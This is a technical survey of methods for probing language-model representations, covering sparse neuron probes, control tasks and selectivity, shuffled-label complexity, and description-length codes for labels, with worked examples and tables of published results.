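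Scaling activations to a common length is a poor way to make probe norms comparable across modern language models. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the models they studied lies along one direction, because a few activations are extremely large. The remaining directions hold 3% of the variance in GPT-2 and 30% in Gemma-2-9B. If both models are scaled to the same total variance, the standard deviation in those directions is about a third as large in GPT-2, so a probe that relies on them would need weights about three times larger to produce the same scores. Leaving out the first token of each text reduced the dominant direction's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B but left it at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

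Full whitening magnifies directions with tiny variance, which may contain mostly noise. Delisle and Tan added one ten-thousandth of the largest variance to every variance before whitening activations. For GPT-2, this constant is more than twice the average variance of the other 767 directions. This makes the whitening only partial, so norms computed afterwards still depend somewhat on the original coordinates.

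### Penalties as priors

A penalty can also express a belief about which weights are likely before one sees the data. By Bayes' rule, the probability of W given the labels is proportional to the likelihood of the labels times a prior p(W). Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum, the training loss plus −log p(W). Minimising the penalised loss therefore finds the most probable W under the prior

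p(W) ∝ exp(−λ‖W‖∗).

Weight decay corresponds in the same way to an independent normal distribution for each weight, with a mean of zero.

Pimentel and colleagues gave a different prior for the nuclear norm, p(W) ∝ exp(−(λ/2)‖W‖∗²), and stated that it is equivalent to a matrix normal distribution. This would require ‖W‖∗² to equal the trace of WᵀW, but that trace is ‖W‖_F². For the 2×2 identity matrix, whose singular values are both 1, the squared nuclear norm is (1 + 1)² = 4, while the trace is 1 + 1 = 2. The two quantities are equal only for matrices of rank 0 or 1, and at rank r the squared nuclear norm can be r times the trace.

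The paper's matrix normal distribution therefore matches weight decay. The prior that matches the training objective is exp(−λ‖W‖∗), without the square. The mistake affects the paper's interpretation of the penalty but not its nuclear-norm results, because training minimised the penalised loss directly.

Written out in full, the cost of W under the corrected prior is

−log p(W) = λ‖W‖∗ − Kd log λ + c,

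where c depends only on the number of classes K and the number of coordinates d. The last two terms make no difference when training one probe with a fixed λ. They do matter when comparing costs across values of λ or across representations of different lengths, so the norm alone is not the whole cost. Pimentel and colleagues also conceded that one can always choose a prior that favours particular probes, which is one reason they turned to measures based on memorisation.

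### Counting neurons

Counting the coordinates a probe uses makes sense only if there is a reason to prefer one set of axes. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) gives a reason for the MLP blocks inside a transformer. Each block applies a non-linear function separately to every hidden unit, or neuron. Rotating the activations before applying this function gives a different result from rotating them afterwards, so single neurons are more likely to be meaningful. The residual stream, the running sum that each layer reads from and adds to, has no preferred axes of this kind.

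A k-sparse probe is a linear classifier that uses at most k neurons. Choosing the best k neurons is computationally hard, so "Finding Neurons in a Haystack" uses several methods. One ranks neurons by the difference between their average activations on inputs with and without the feature. Another, adaptive thresholding, trains a probe, keeps the neurons with the largest weights and repeats with a smaller k. For small k, an exact algorithm can prove that its choice is optimal. The classifier is then retrained on the chosen neurons.

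Gurnee and colleagues trained sparse probes for more than 100 features in seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and reduced k, the number of neurons a probe could use, from 256 to 1. Single neurons were enough to recognise some contexts, such as French text or Go code. For the phrase "social security", many individual neurons also responded to other phrases, but the sum of three neurons' activations separated it from them almost perfectly. Larger models needed fewer neurons on average, though the number needed for parts of speech changed little with scale.

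A probe may need a higher k because its feature combines several simpler ones, even if the network does not store any of them in a tangled way. For example, a model might have separate neurons for *living*, *female* and *plays soccer*. A probe for living female soccer players would then do badly with one neuron and well with three.

More recent work plots similar curves and adds random neurons as a baseline. Wang and colleagues trained ℓ1-penalised probes to tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, and adjusted the penalty until 0.01–0.5% of the weights were non-zero. Probes retrained on about 10 of the selected coordinates still worked well. Probes trained on random subsets also did better than chance, but the gap between them and the probes on selected coordinates grew as the subsets shrank. All the coordinates came from the hidden states of all layers, where the argument for preferred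 axes is weaker.

In *NeuroActiSep*, Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026) used a model's neurons to predict whether it was about to answer a factual question incorrectly. On TriviaQA, AUROC generally rose quickly over the first few hundred neurons and then levelled off, with peaks at 256 or 512. Selected neurons beat random ones from the same layers at every set size from 4 to 256, most clearly at the smallest. With thousands of neurons, however, random sets did slightly better than selected ones on the dataset used for selection.

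A probe on just 16 neurons also beat a linear probe on the whole final residual stream. Derogar Odolou and colleagues used the same ℓ2 penalty for all their linear probes but did not scale the inputs, so the penalty's effective strength differed between neurons and the residual stream. This may explain part of the neurons' advantage.

The number of neurons a penalised probe keeps can also vary widely between studies. The ℓ1 probes for hallucination in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) kept 2 to 9 of 348,160 neurons. A probe with 8 neurons reached an AUROC of 0.974 on biomedical questions, but one with 4 reached only 0.628 on open-domain web questions. The ℓ1 probes in *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026), a study of hallucination in medical language models, kept 1,619 to 3,806 neurons, with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.85. The two studies used different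 models and data, but a gap this large is a reason not to treat the count as a property of hallucination itself.

A small neuron count also does not identify a unique set of neurons. Cavus and colleagues found that 19 of the 22 neurons selected in one model had a correlation above 0.7 with some neuron outside the set, and an ℓ1 penalty selects among such near-duplicates almost arbitrarily. At most a quarter of the selected neurons were also among the top-ranked ones under an ℓ2 penalty. Rescaling can change the selection too. When *Readable but Not Controllable* ranked neurons by raw activation and by a normalised measure of their contribution, the two top-50 lists shared only one to four neurons.

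The count k also doesn't reflect how many neurons were available to choose from. There are more than 10⁴⁴ ways to pick 9 neurons out of 348,160, so a probe that can use any 9 is much more flexible than one restricted to 9 fixed in advance. Choosing neurons on one dataset and testing them on another, as Derogar Odolou and colleagues did, limits the advantage from this flexibility.

Probes can also be sparse in the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few active features out of a much larger learned set. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the top k features for 113 classification tasks. Average AUROC rose with k, and they settled on 16 features for interpretability and 128 for performance. When training data were plentiful and balanced, adding these probes to a set of ordinary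 ones and picking the best for each task on validation data slightly lowered average performance. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features.

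## Capacity to memorise: control tasks and shuffled labels

Parameter counts, ranks and norms describe a probe's weights, which makes them awkward for comparing different kinds of probe. A more direct test of flexibility is to give a probe labels that follow no rule and see how many it can learn. This test doesn't require access to the weights, so it works equally well for a linear probe and a deep network. The result depends on how the labels are randomised and whether accuracy is measured on training or held-out words.

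### Building a control task

Hewitt and Liang wanted to know how well a probe could do by memorising words. They built a control task for part-of-speech labelling as follows:

1. Take every word type in the corpus.
2. For each type, draw one of the 45 part-of-speech labels at random, independently of the other types. The draws follow the frequencies of the real labels, so common labels stay common.
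3. Give every token the label drawn for its type, whatever the sentence. If *run* draws "adverb", it counts as an adverb in both "they run" and "a long run", in the training text and in the held-out text.
4. Train a new probe of the same kind on these labels, and measure its accuracy on held-out text.

To succeed, the probe has to identify the word type from the vector and memorise the label for that type. Grammatical information doesn't help, and neither do the labels of other words.

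Even a perfect memory cannot reach 100%, because some held-out words never occur in the training text. If s is the share of held-out tokens whose type does occur there, and m is the accuracy of guessing on the rest, the ceiling is

s + (1 − s)m.

For example, if s = 96% and m = 10%, the ceiling would be 96.4%. The highest control accuracy implied by Hewitt and Liang's figures is 95.5%, for an MLP on an untrained network, so the ceiling in their data cannot be much lower than that.

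Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe with high selectivity predicts parts of speech well but is bad at memorising arbitrary labels for words.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a blog post about the paper, uses a toy language to explain why memorising words is a problem. The language has three parts of speech, Q, R and S, and the model has learned to distinguish Q from the other two but not R from S. If the model's vectors also identify each word, a probe can learn from its training labels which words are R and which are S. It then labels all three parts of speech correctly, and its high accuracy is misleading because the model never learned to distinguish R from S.

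The control for dependency edge prediction needs a different kind of random label, because the answer is a position in the sentence. Each word type is randomly assigned one of three rules with equal probability: its head is always the word itself, always the first word of the sentence, or always the last. The probe scores each candidate head separately, using that candidate's vector, so it has to recognise which vectors belong to the first and last words as well as memorise the rule for each word type.

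### Linear and non-linear probes on ELMo1

Hewitt and Liang ran their main study on ELMo1. With the default settings, a linear probe was 97.2% accurate on parts of speech and 71.2% accurate on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. An MLP with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The MLP was 0.1 percentage points better at the real task and 21.6 points better at memorising. Hewitt and Liang suggested that the MLP's greater flexibility might explain its small advantage on the real task.

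The linear probe's 71.2% is also high for a task with 45 arbitrary labels. This is partly because the thousand most common word types make up well over half of ordinary English text. A linear probe on 1,024 coordinates can assign any labels to 1,024 linearly independent vectors, because it can choose their scores freely. If each word type had a single vector, the probe could therefore memorise about a thousand common words perfectly. But ELMo1 gives different tokens of the same word different vectors, which makes the task harder.

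Hewitt and Liang also compared the errors of ten linear probes and ten MLPs on the real task. The MLPs were better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases such as "rental equipment", where *rental* is an adjective. But they often labelled singular proper nouns ending in -s, such as *Systems* in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural. The linear probes made this mistake much less often. Hewitt and Liang hypothesised, but did not test, that an MLP can detect signs of a plural and signs of a proper noun separately and combine them itself, even when the representation doesn't make the combined distinction.

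### Two probes with 10,690 weights

Probes with the same number of parameters can differ in control accuracy. The table lists six probes on ELMo1 in order of control accuracy. The weight counts exclude bias terms, and some selectivities differ by 0.1 from the difference between the listed accuracies because of rounding.

| Probe | Weights | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
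| Linear, rank 10 | 10,690 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Linear, full matrix | 46,080 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 10 | 10,690 | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| MLP, two hidden layers of 10 | 10,790 | 97.2% | 81.7% | 15.4 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 1,000 | 1,069,000 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, two hidden layers of 1,000 | 2,069,000 | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |

(In one passage, Hewitt and Liang give the width of their narrow MLPs as 45, but the caption of their results table and the rest of the paper give 10.)

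The width-10 MLP has the same number of weights as the rank-10 linear probe but scores 16.6 points higher on the control task. It also memorises more than the full linear probe, which has over four times as many weights. The full linear probe is therefore more complex than the MLP by parameter count but less complex by control accuracy.

The geometry of the two families explains the gap. If a linear probe gives two vectors the same label, it also gives that label to every point on the line segment between them. This is because the label scores higher than every other label at both ends, and the difference between two labels' scores changes linearly along the segment. Each label therefore occupies a single convex region. Random labels do not fit this pattern, since the words that share a label may be scattered anywhere.

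Each hidden unit in the MLP is on when its input is positive and off otherwise, so ten units have up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 on/off combinations. Within each combination the MLP behaves like a linear probe, but the linear rule differs between combinations, so a label can occupy several separate regions. Because the rules share the same 10,690 weights, training cannot choose them independently, which is one reason the narrow MLP still memorises less than the wide one.

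Limiting the rank of a linear probe does little to stop it from memorising. A probe of rank 2 can still fit any labelling of the same 1,024 linearly independent vectors. With 45 directions spaced evenly around a circle, one for each label, V can send every vector to the unit vector in its label's direction. If the rows of U are those same unit vectors, the correct label always gets the highest score, because a unit vector's inner product with itself is larger than with any other unit vector. However, neighbouring labels are only 8° apart, so training may struggle to find such a solution, and the argument does not extend to larger sets of vectors. Consistent with this, Hewitt and Liang measured only a modest fall in control accuracy at rank 10, from 71.2% to 64.0%.

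Across all the part-of-speech probes in Hewitt and Liang's results table, real accuracy ranges only from 97.0% to 97.5%, while control accuracy ranges from 64.0% to 94.1%. Selectivity on this task therefore depends almost entirely on control accuracy, and falls as control accuracy rises.

### Six ways to restrain a probe

Hewitt and Liang tried six methods of making probes less complex, and looked for settings that raised selectivity without much loss of real accuracy. Four of them worked:

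- Hidden width. For MLPs, 10 hidden units worked well on parts of speech, and 50 on dependency edges.
- Rank. For linear probes, rank 10 raised part-of-speech selectivity from 26.0 to 33.0.
- Training data. Training on 4,000 or 400 sentences instead of 39,832 raised selectivity on parts of speech, but on dependency edges it cost a lot of real accuracy.
- Weight decay. The right strength raised selectivity, especially on dependency edges, but it was hard to know in advance which strength that would be.

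The other two, dropout and early stopping, did not work reliably. Dropout, the most popular way of regularising probes at the time, sets a random share of a probe's inputs or hidden units to zero at each training step. Early stopping here meant ending training after a fixed number of steps, between 1,500 and 50,000 instead of the usual maximum of 100,000. Early stopping made little difference on parts of speech but raised the selectivity of MLPs on dependency edges.

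The table gives selectivity under the default settings, with 40% dropout, and with the setting that Hewitt and Liang picked by hand for each probe. The bilinear probe is the linear probe's counterpart for pairs of words. It scores word j as the head of word i by hⱼᵀAhᵢ, where A is a trained matrix.

| Task and probe | Default | 40% dropout | Hand-picked setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, linear | 26.0 | 29.8 | 33.0 (rank 10) |
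| Parts of speech, MLP with one hidden layer | 4.5 | 4.1 | 16.6 (width 10) |
| Parts of speech, MLP with two hidden layers | 4.2 | 3.4 | 15.4 (width 10) |
| Dependency edges, bilinear | 6.6 | 16.7 | 7.9 (weight decay 0.01) |
| Dependency edges, MLP with one hidden layer | −0.7 | 0.7 | 6.2 (weight decay 0.1) |
| Dependency edges, MLP with two hidden layers | 1.9 | 1.3 | 3.0 (width 50) |

Dropout made the linear and bilinear probes more selective but did little for the MLPs, and it made the MLPs slightly less selective on parts of speech. The bilinear probe was much more selective with dropout than with the hand-picked setting, and its accuracy on the real task was only 0.6 points lower. The paper's text rates dropout lower than these figures warrant, partly because it quotes the bilinear probe's 16.7 as a result without regularisation.

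Dropout, a standard method of regularisation, can fail to discourage memorising. It is meant to help a model do well on new examples, and the control task also measures accuracy on new examples. A probe that has learned "*run* is an adverb" has to recognise *run* in sentences it has not seen, so anything that makes it better at recognising words can raise control accuracy. With 40% dropout, the control accuracy of the one-layer MLP rose from 92.8% to 93.4%.

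Hewitt and Liang found that training on less data raised selectivity, and they read this as support for their expectation that general rules take fewer examples to learn than arbitrary labels. But a smaller training set also contains fewer word types, which reduces s and lowers the ceiling on control accuracy. Some of the gain in selectivity would therefore appear even if the probe memorised every word it saw.

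On dependency edges, no MLP was both highly selective and as accurate as the default MLPs. The default bilinear probe was 89.0% accurate and the default one-layer MLP 92.3%. With weight decay chosen for selectivity, the MLP was still 90.5% accurate. Hewitt and Liang concluded that a bilinear function cannot extract some of what ELMo1 encodes about syntactic trees, so an MLP can be worth using despite its low selectivity.

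### Shuffling labels among tokens

In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel and colleagues measured memorisation differently. They shuffled the real labels among all the tokens in the training set, trained a probe on the result, and recorded its accuracy on that same training set. This accuracy is the probe's label-shuffled complexity. Two tokens of *run* can now have different labels, so remembering one label for each word type is no longer enough to fit them all.

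The fully shuffled version also shuffles the words before feeding them to the language model. Networks memorise structured inputs more easily than noise, even when the labels are random. In real text, a probe might use grammatical patterns to distinguish tokens, and shuffling the words removes those patterns. Comparing the two measures shows how much a probe benefits from the structure of real text. The fully shuffled version applies only to contextual representations, because word order doesn't affect a fastText or one-hot vector.

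| | Control task | Label-shuffled | Fully shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| What gets its own random label | Each word type | Each token | Each token |
| Text given to the language model | Real sentences | Real sentences | Words in random order |
| Accuracy measured on | Held-out text | Training set | Training set |
| What the probe has to tell apart | Word types | Individual tokens | Individual tokens |

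The row about labels explains the row about accuracy. In a control task, a word keeps its label in the held-out text, so a probe that has memorised the label can use it there. When labels are shuffled among tokens, even the most flexible probe would do no better than chance on new tokens, so memorisation of shuffled labels can be measured only on the training set.

Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 networks for each combination of language, representation and task. They drew the number of hidden layers from 0 to 5, the hidden width from 32 to 1,024, and the dropout rate from 0 to 0.5. They trained each architecture once on the real labels and once on shuffled ones, then plotted real-label accuracy on the vertical axis and shuffled-label accuracy on the horizontal. For dependency parsing, they shuffled the heads within each sentence, so the targets no longer formed a tree.

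This measure is close to a standard quantity in learning theory, Rademacher complexity. For a family F of functions that output +1 or −1, it is the average over random labels σ₁, …, σₙ, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, of

max over f in F of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ f(hᵢ).

The sum counts correct predictions minus incorrect ones, so if the best function in the family has training accuracy A, the maximum is 2A − 1. The complexity is 1 for a family that can fit any labels and 0 for one that does no better than a coin toss. Label-shuffled complexity uses a shuffle of the actual labels instead of coin-toss labels, and the function that training finds instead of the best one in the family. Its scale does not start at zero, because a probe that always predicts the most common label is correct on that label's share of the tokens.

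The score also depends on the representation. In fastText, all tokens of a word type have the same vector, so a probe has to give them all the same label. Suppose *run* occurs four times, and shuffling gives these tokens the labels noun, verb, noun and determiner. The best probe on fastText gets two of the four right. BERT gives each occurrence its own vector, so a flexible enough probe can get all four right. The same probe architecture can look more complex on BERT than on fastText purely because BERT gives it more distinct inputs.

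### The objection from word identity

In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) raised a related objection to control tasks. They wanted to replace the separate probe with the language model itself, so they rewrote each labelling task as text that ends where the label should come. They then kept GPT-2's weights fixed and trained a prefix, a sequence of artificial word vectors placed before the text, to make GPT-2 produce the right label.

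To check how much the prefix could learn on its own, they reset GPT-2's weights to random values. They also built a control task by giving each distinct word a random part of speech. The two checks disagreed:

| Method | GPT-2, parts of speech | GPT-2, control task | Random GPT-2, parts of speech | Random GPT-2, control task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28% | 74.48% | 13.14% | 7.66% |
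| MLP probe | 94.01% | 69.58% | 47.89% | 45.71% |
| Linear probe | 89.56% | 48.75% | 38.84% | 35.76% |

On the random network, prompting was barely more accurate than always guessing the most common part of speech (12.58%). This suggests that the prefix learns very little by itself. But on the trained network, prompting had the highest control accuracy and the lowest selectivity, 19.80, compared with 24.43 for the MLP and 40.81 for the linear probe.

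Li and colleagues blamed the assumption behind control tasks that no representation can encode random labels, so control accuracy must be due to the probe alone. But control accuracy also depends on the representation. It fell for all three methods when they were applied to the random network, from 74.48% to 7.66% for prompting. A representation that makes word identity easy to read also makes random labels for words easy to learn.

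*Designing and Interpreting Probes* already contains most of a reply. It defines selectivity for a probe family on a *given* representation, and treats word identity as the confounder that the control is supposed to expose. To solve a control task, a probe needs the word's identity, which the representation supplies, and a memory of which label goes with which word. Only the probe can supply that memory, because the labels did not exist when the language model was trained. Hewitt and Liang also knew that control accuracy varies between representations, and used its variation across ELMo's layers to question the usual ranking of those layers.

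Given this objection, control accuracy cannot be treated as a property of the probe alone. Selectivity can compare probes on the same representation, but a difference in selectivity between two representations may only mean that one of them makes words easier to identify. The objection does not show that prompting avoids memorising. On the trained GPT-2, the prefix learned arbitrary labels for most words, so it can do more than read out grammar. It may have failed on the random network for a reason other than an inability to memorise. Li and colleagues suggest that a prefix works by steering the network's own computation, and that noise in a random network interferes with this. They also acknowledge that their method still has trained parameters and may learn the task by itself.

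The comparison between the MLP and the linear probe is also confounded by a difference in inputs. The linear probe took only GPT-2's last layer as input, while the MLP took a trained mixture of all twelve. Some of the difference in their control accuracies may therefore come from their inputs rather than their flexibility.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues proposed control functions as a better criterion than control tasks. A control function c leaves the labels unchanged and transforms each representation vector, for example to remove information. One then estimates the resulting drop in mutual information with the property, I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)). According to Belinkov, later work by Zhu and Rudzicz found the two criteria almost equivalent, both in theory and in experiments.

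### Controls in current research

Control tasks are still standard advice, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends that every probing study report a control-task baseline. But it describes a control task as one that "assigns random labels to inputs", which omits the requirement that every occurrence of a word get the same label. Without a rule of this kind, accuracy on held-out data doesn't measure memorisation.

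Some recent studies use this kind of control. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) shuffles the training labels but tests the probe on the real ones. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) reports a similar check for probes that sort the evidence given to a language model into three classes. Across 13 models, accuracy ranged from 0.69 to 0.91 with real labels and from 0.326 to 0.341 with shuffled labels, which is close to the one-in-three rate of guessing. A result like this helps rule out errors such as test labels leaking into the training data. It doesn't measure the probe's complexity, because even a probe with a million hidden units should score about one in three.

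*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) used a more demanding control when looking for task information in function vectors, which make a language model perform a task when researchers add them to its activations. On naming the colour of an object, an MLP probe had the right answer in its top ten guesses at least 82% of the time in all six models. A control probe did as well or better in every case, so the researchers rejected all six apparent successes. The task has only about eight possible colours, and a probe can do well by ranking the common ones first.

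Control tasks suit properties of words, and Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to extend them to whole sentences. They are also sometimes unnecessary. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count letters, used entirely different words for training and testing, so s in the ceiling formula is zero and a probe that only memorises words cannot beat guessing. Its probes were more than 80% accurate in most layers, so they had not simply memorised words. However, a probe tested on new words may still compute the count itself from information about the word's spelling, which is the other worry about flexible probes.

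In other settings, researchers need a substitute for the word type, which for sequences is often position. *Refit the Probe* (2026) tested networks on formal tasks such as tracking whether a count is odd or even. Its control moved whole sequences of labels from one input to another, so that each label stayed at its original position. Control accuracy was within a quarter of a percentage point of the accuracy of guessing from position alone, while the real probes were 93.8% to 100% accurate.

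Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, used two controls for a hidden state's position in the chain of thought. They let a language model reason step by step, saved its hidden state at each generated token, and inserted each state into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. They labelled a state "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" otherwise. For each of 25 tasks, they trained a linear probe to predict this label from the state. Earlier states recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could do well by detecting a state's position in the chain.

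- In the origin control, every position in the chain gets one random label, which all states at that position share. This is Hewitt and Liang's design with positions in place of word types, and it measures how well a probe can identify positions and memorise a label for each.
- In the within-position control, the real labels are shuffled among the states at the same position. Each position keeps its true success rate, but the label no longer depends on the individual state. This measures how much a probe gains from knowing the success rate of each position.

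The table gives the average AUROC over the 25 tasks, where 0.5 is chance.

| Model | Real labels | Origin control | Within-position control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

The origin control shows that the probes can decode position to some extent, but on average position explains little of their success. The results differ greatly between tasks. For Llama on multi-step arithmetic, the within-position control reached about 0.70, against 0.88 for the real labels, so position alone could account for much of that result. For Qwen on a causal judgement task, the real probe scored only 0.524. Its advantage over the within-position control was 0.042, less than the standard deviation of 0.053 across the parts of the data on which Mehrafarin and Konstas tested it.

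## Description length of the labels

A control task tests a probe on random labels, so the experimenter has two accuracies to compare. Voita and Titov proposed using a single number for the real task, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the representations. A probe that predicts well shortens the message. But the message also has to convey the probe, directly or indirectly, so a complicated or slowly learned rule lengthens it.

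### Sending labels with a probe

Suppose a sender and a receiver both hold the representations x₁, …, xₙ of n words. Only the sender knows the labels y₁, …, yₙ, each of which is one of K classes. Without a probe, she can send the labels with a uniform code, which takes log₂ K bits per label and n log₂ K bits in total.

A probe lets her give likely labels shorter codewords. According to Kraft's inequality, a code that needs no separators between codewords exists for lengths ℓ(y) whenever the sum of 2^(−ℓ(y)) over all labels is at most 1. Probabilities sum to 1, so lengths of −log₂ p(y | x), rounded up, always satisfy it. If the sender encodes all the labels together, she rounds only once, and the message is within one bit of

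−log₂ [p(y₁ | x₁) × … × p(yₙ | xₙ)] = −Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ).

This description length is n times the cross-entropy loss, so training a probe is the same as looking for a short code. Compared with a code that uses only the overall label frequencies, the probe's code cannot save more bits on average than the mutual information between representations and labels.

The formula assumes that the receiver already has the probe. He doesn't, because the sender trained it on labels he has not seen. If the probe were free, she could memorise every label in its weights and then send the labels for almost nothing. A two-part code closes this loophole by adding the cost of the weights θ:

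L(θ) − Σᵢ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ).

To set L(θ), the two agree beforehand on a prior α over weights and a precision ε to which they round each of the m weights. The small region of weights that round to θ has a prior probability of about α(θ)εᵐ, so encoding θ takes −log₂(α(θ)εᵐ) bits.

This is very wasteful for large probes. Hewitt and Liang's MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units has 2,069,000 weights. At 16 bits each, they would take 33 million bits, while the uniform code for all 950,028 training labels takes only 5.2 million.

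### The variational code

Most weights do not need 16 bits, because they can change a good deal without affecting the predictions. The variational code takes advantage of this. The sender trains a whole distribution β over weights instead of a single setting, and the codelength is

L_var = KL(β ‖ α) − E_β [Σᵢ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)],

where E_β is the average over weights drawn from β. The justification for the first term is known as the bits-back argument:

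1. The sender draws θ from β. For the random choice she uses bits from some other message that she also wants to send. This uses up −log₂(β(θ)εᵐ) bits of that message.
2. She sends θ, which costs −log₂(α(θ)εᵐ) bits, and then the labels.
3. The receiver decodes the labels, repeats her training to obtain β, and works out which bits led her to θ. He now has that part of the other message at no extra cost.

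The net description length of the weights is log₂(β(θ)/α(θ)), which averages to the KL divergence, and the precision ε cancels. For example, if the prior for a weight is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the weight adds 3.3 bits when training narrows it to 1 ± 0.1, 1.2 bits when training narrows it to 1 ± 0.5, and nothing when training leaves it at the prior.

Training minimises L_var directly. The negative of L_var is the evidence lower bound, the usual objective of variational Bayesian methods, so any of those methods yields a codelength. Voita and Titov used one that has a prior favouring sparse networks and removes unneeded units during training.

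### The online code

The online code never sends weights. The sender and receiver agree on an architecture, a random seed, a learning algorithm and a list of block boundaries t₁ < t₂ < … < t_S = n. She sends the first t₁ labels with the uniform code. Both then train the same probe on those labels, and she uses it to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue in this way until he has all the labels. The total is

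L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σₛ Σᵢ log₂ p_θₛ(yᵢ | xᵢ),

where s runs from 1 to S − 1, θₛ are the weights after training on the first tₛ labels, and i runs over the next block, from tₛ + 1 to tₛ₊₁. Voita and Titov used eleven boundaries. The first came after 0.1% of the data, and each later one came after about twice as much data as the one before, up to the full set.

Here is a small invented example with 80 labels, four classes and two properties, A and B. The losses are in bits per label.

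| Labels sent | Probe trained on | Loss, A | Bits, A | Loss, B | Bits, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | Nothing (uniform code) | 2.0 | 20 | 2.0 | 20 |
| 11–20 | 10 labels | 1.2 | 12 | 1.8 | 18 |
| 21–40 | 20 labels | 0.7 | 14 | 1.4 | 28 |
| 41–80 | 40 labels | 0.4 | 16 | 0.9 | 36 |
| Total | | | 62 | | 102 |

The uniform code would take 160 bits for either property. Suppose that the final probe for each property, trained on all 80 labels, has a loss of 0.3 bits per label. The properties look equally easy from these losses, but B's labels take 40 more bits to send because the probe learns B more slowly.

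If the receiver had the final probe from the start, the sender could send either set of labels in 80 × 0.3 = 24 bits. Voita and Titov interpret the difference as the cost of the model:

model cost = L_online − (loss of the final probe, summed over the same labels).

It comes to 38 bits for A and 78 for B. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) uses the same quantity and describes it as the area between the learning curve and the final loss. The paper notes that measuring it requires enough data for the final model to converge.

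The variational code is longer when a rule needs many precisely set weights, while the online code is longer when the rule takes many examples to learn. Voita and Titov argue that both lengths reflect how regular the relation between representations and labels is. They also see earlier researchers' habits of shrinking the probe or its training set as indirect ways of accounting for the effort these codes measure.

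### Codelengths for control tasks

Voita and Titov tested the codes on Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech data, with the unregularised two-layer MLP whose selectivity had been among the lowest. Each cell below gives the real task first and the control task second. The uniform code takes about 5,095 kbits (the paper's compression ratios imply that a kbit here is 1,024 bits).

| ELMo layer | Accuracy | Variational code (kbits) | Online code (kbits) |
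|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% / 96.3% | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% / 91.9% | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% / 89.4% | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

On layer 0, the probe is more accurate on random labels than on real parts of speech. This layer contains no information about context, so a fixed random label for each word is easy to memorise, but the part of speech of a word like *run* is hard to predict because it depends on the sentence. Both codes still give the real parts of speech a shorter description length, as expected, because the probe has to store a lot of arbitrary information to reach 96.3% accuracy on the random labels.

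The variational method started with a probe that had 1,024 inputs and two hidden layers of 1,000 units, then removed unneeded inputs and units. The weight counts below are calculated from the remaining layer sizes and the 45 output classes.

| ELMo layer and task | Inputs and hidden units left | Weights left |
|---|---|---|
| 0, real | 406–33–49 | 17,220 |
| 0, control | 427–214–137 | 126,861 |
| 1, real | 664–55–35 | 40,020 |
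| 1, control | 824–272–260 | 306,548 |
| 2, real | 750–75–41 | 61,170 |
| 2, control | 815–308–481 | 420,813 |

Each control probe kept at least about seven times as many weights as the real one. Hewitt and Liang found their narrow probes by trying different widths, whereas here training produced the narrow architecture. The size of the probe left after training still can't replace the codelength. Layer 0 has the smallest probe for the real task but the longest code, because without context the probe leaves many labels uncertain.

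Part of the success on control tasks follows from how the tasks are built. The labels of different word types are independent random draws, so any code for them needs, on average, at least the entropy of one draw times the number of word types. With 40,000 word types and 4 bits per draw, the minimum would be 160,000 bits for any probe. Comparisons of two representations on a real task have no such guarantee.

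Voita and Titov also made that comparison on seven tasks, between trained ELMo and a version with random weights above layer 0. For part-of-speech labelling on ELMo1 (with a different dataset and probe), the random version was 95.7% accurate and the trained version 97.8%, but the random version's variational code was 31% longer and its online code 53% longer. For most tasks, layer 0's code was about twice as long as a trained contextual layer's.

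### Does codelength remove the need to choose settings?

Voita and Titov claim that codelength, unlike accuracy, needs no manual search for probe settings. To support this, they repeated the experiment with ten MLP probes with one or two hidden layers and a width of 50, 100, 250, 500 or 1,000. On layer 0, the results ranged as follows.

| Layer 0, ten probes | Real task | Control task |
|---|---|---|
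| Accuracy | 93.5–93.7% | 92.7–97.2% |
| Variational code (kbits) | 159–163 | 254–336 |
| Online code (kbits) | 163–173 | 275–438 |

On layer 0, accuracy was higher on the control task than on the real task for eight of the ten probes, all except the two of width 50. Codelength was longer on the control task for all ten. On layers 1 and 2, accuracy, like codelength, favored the real task for every probe.

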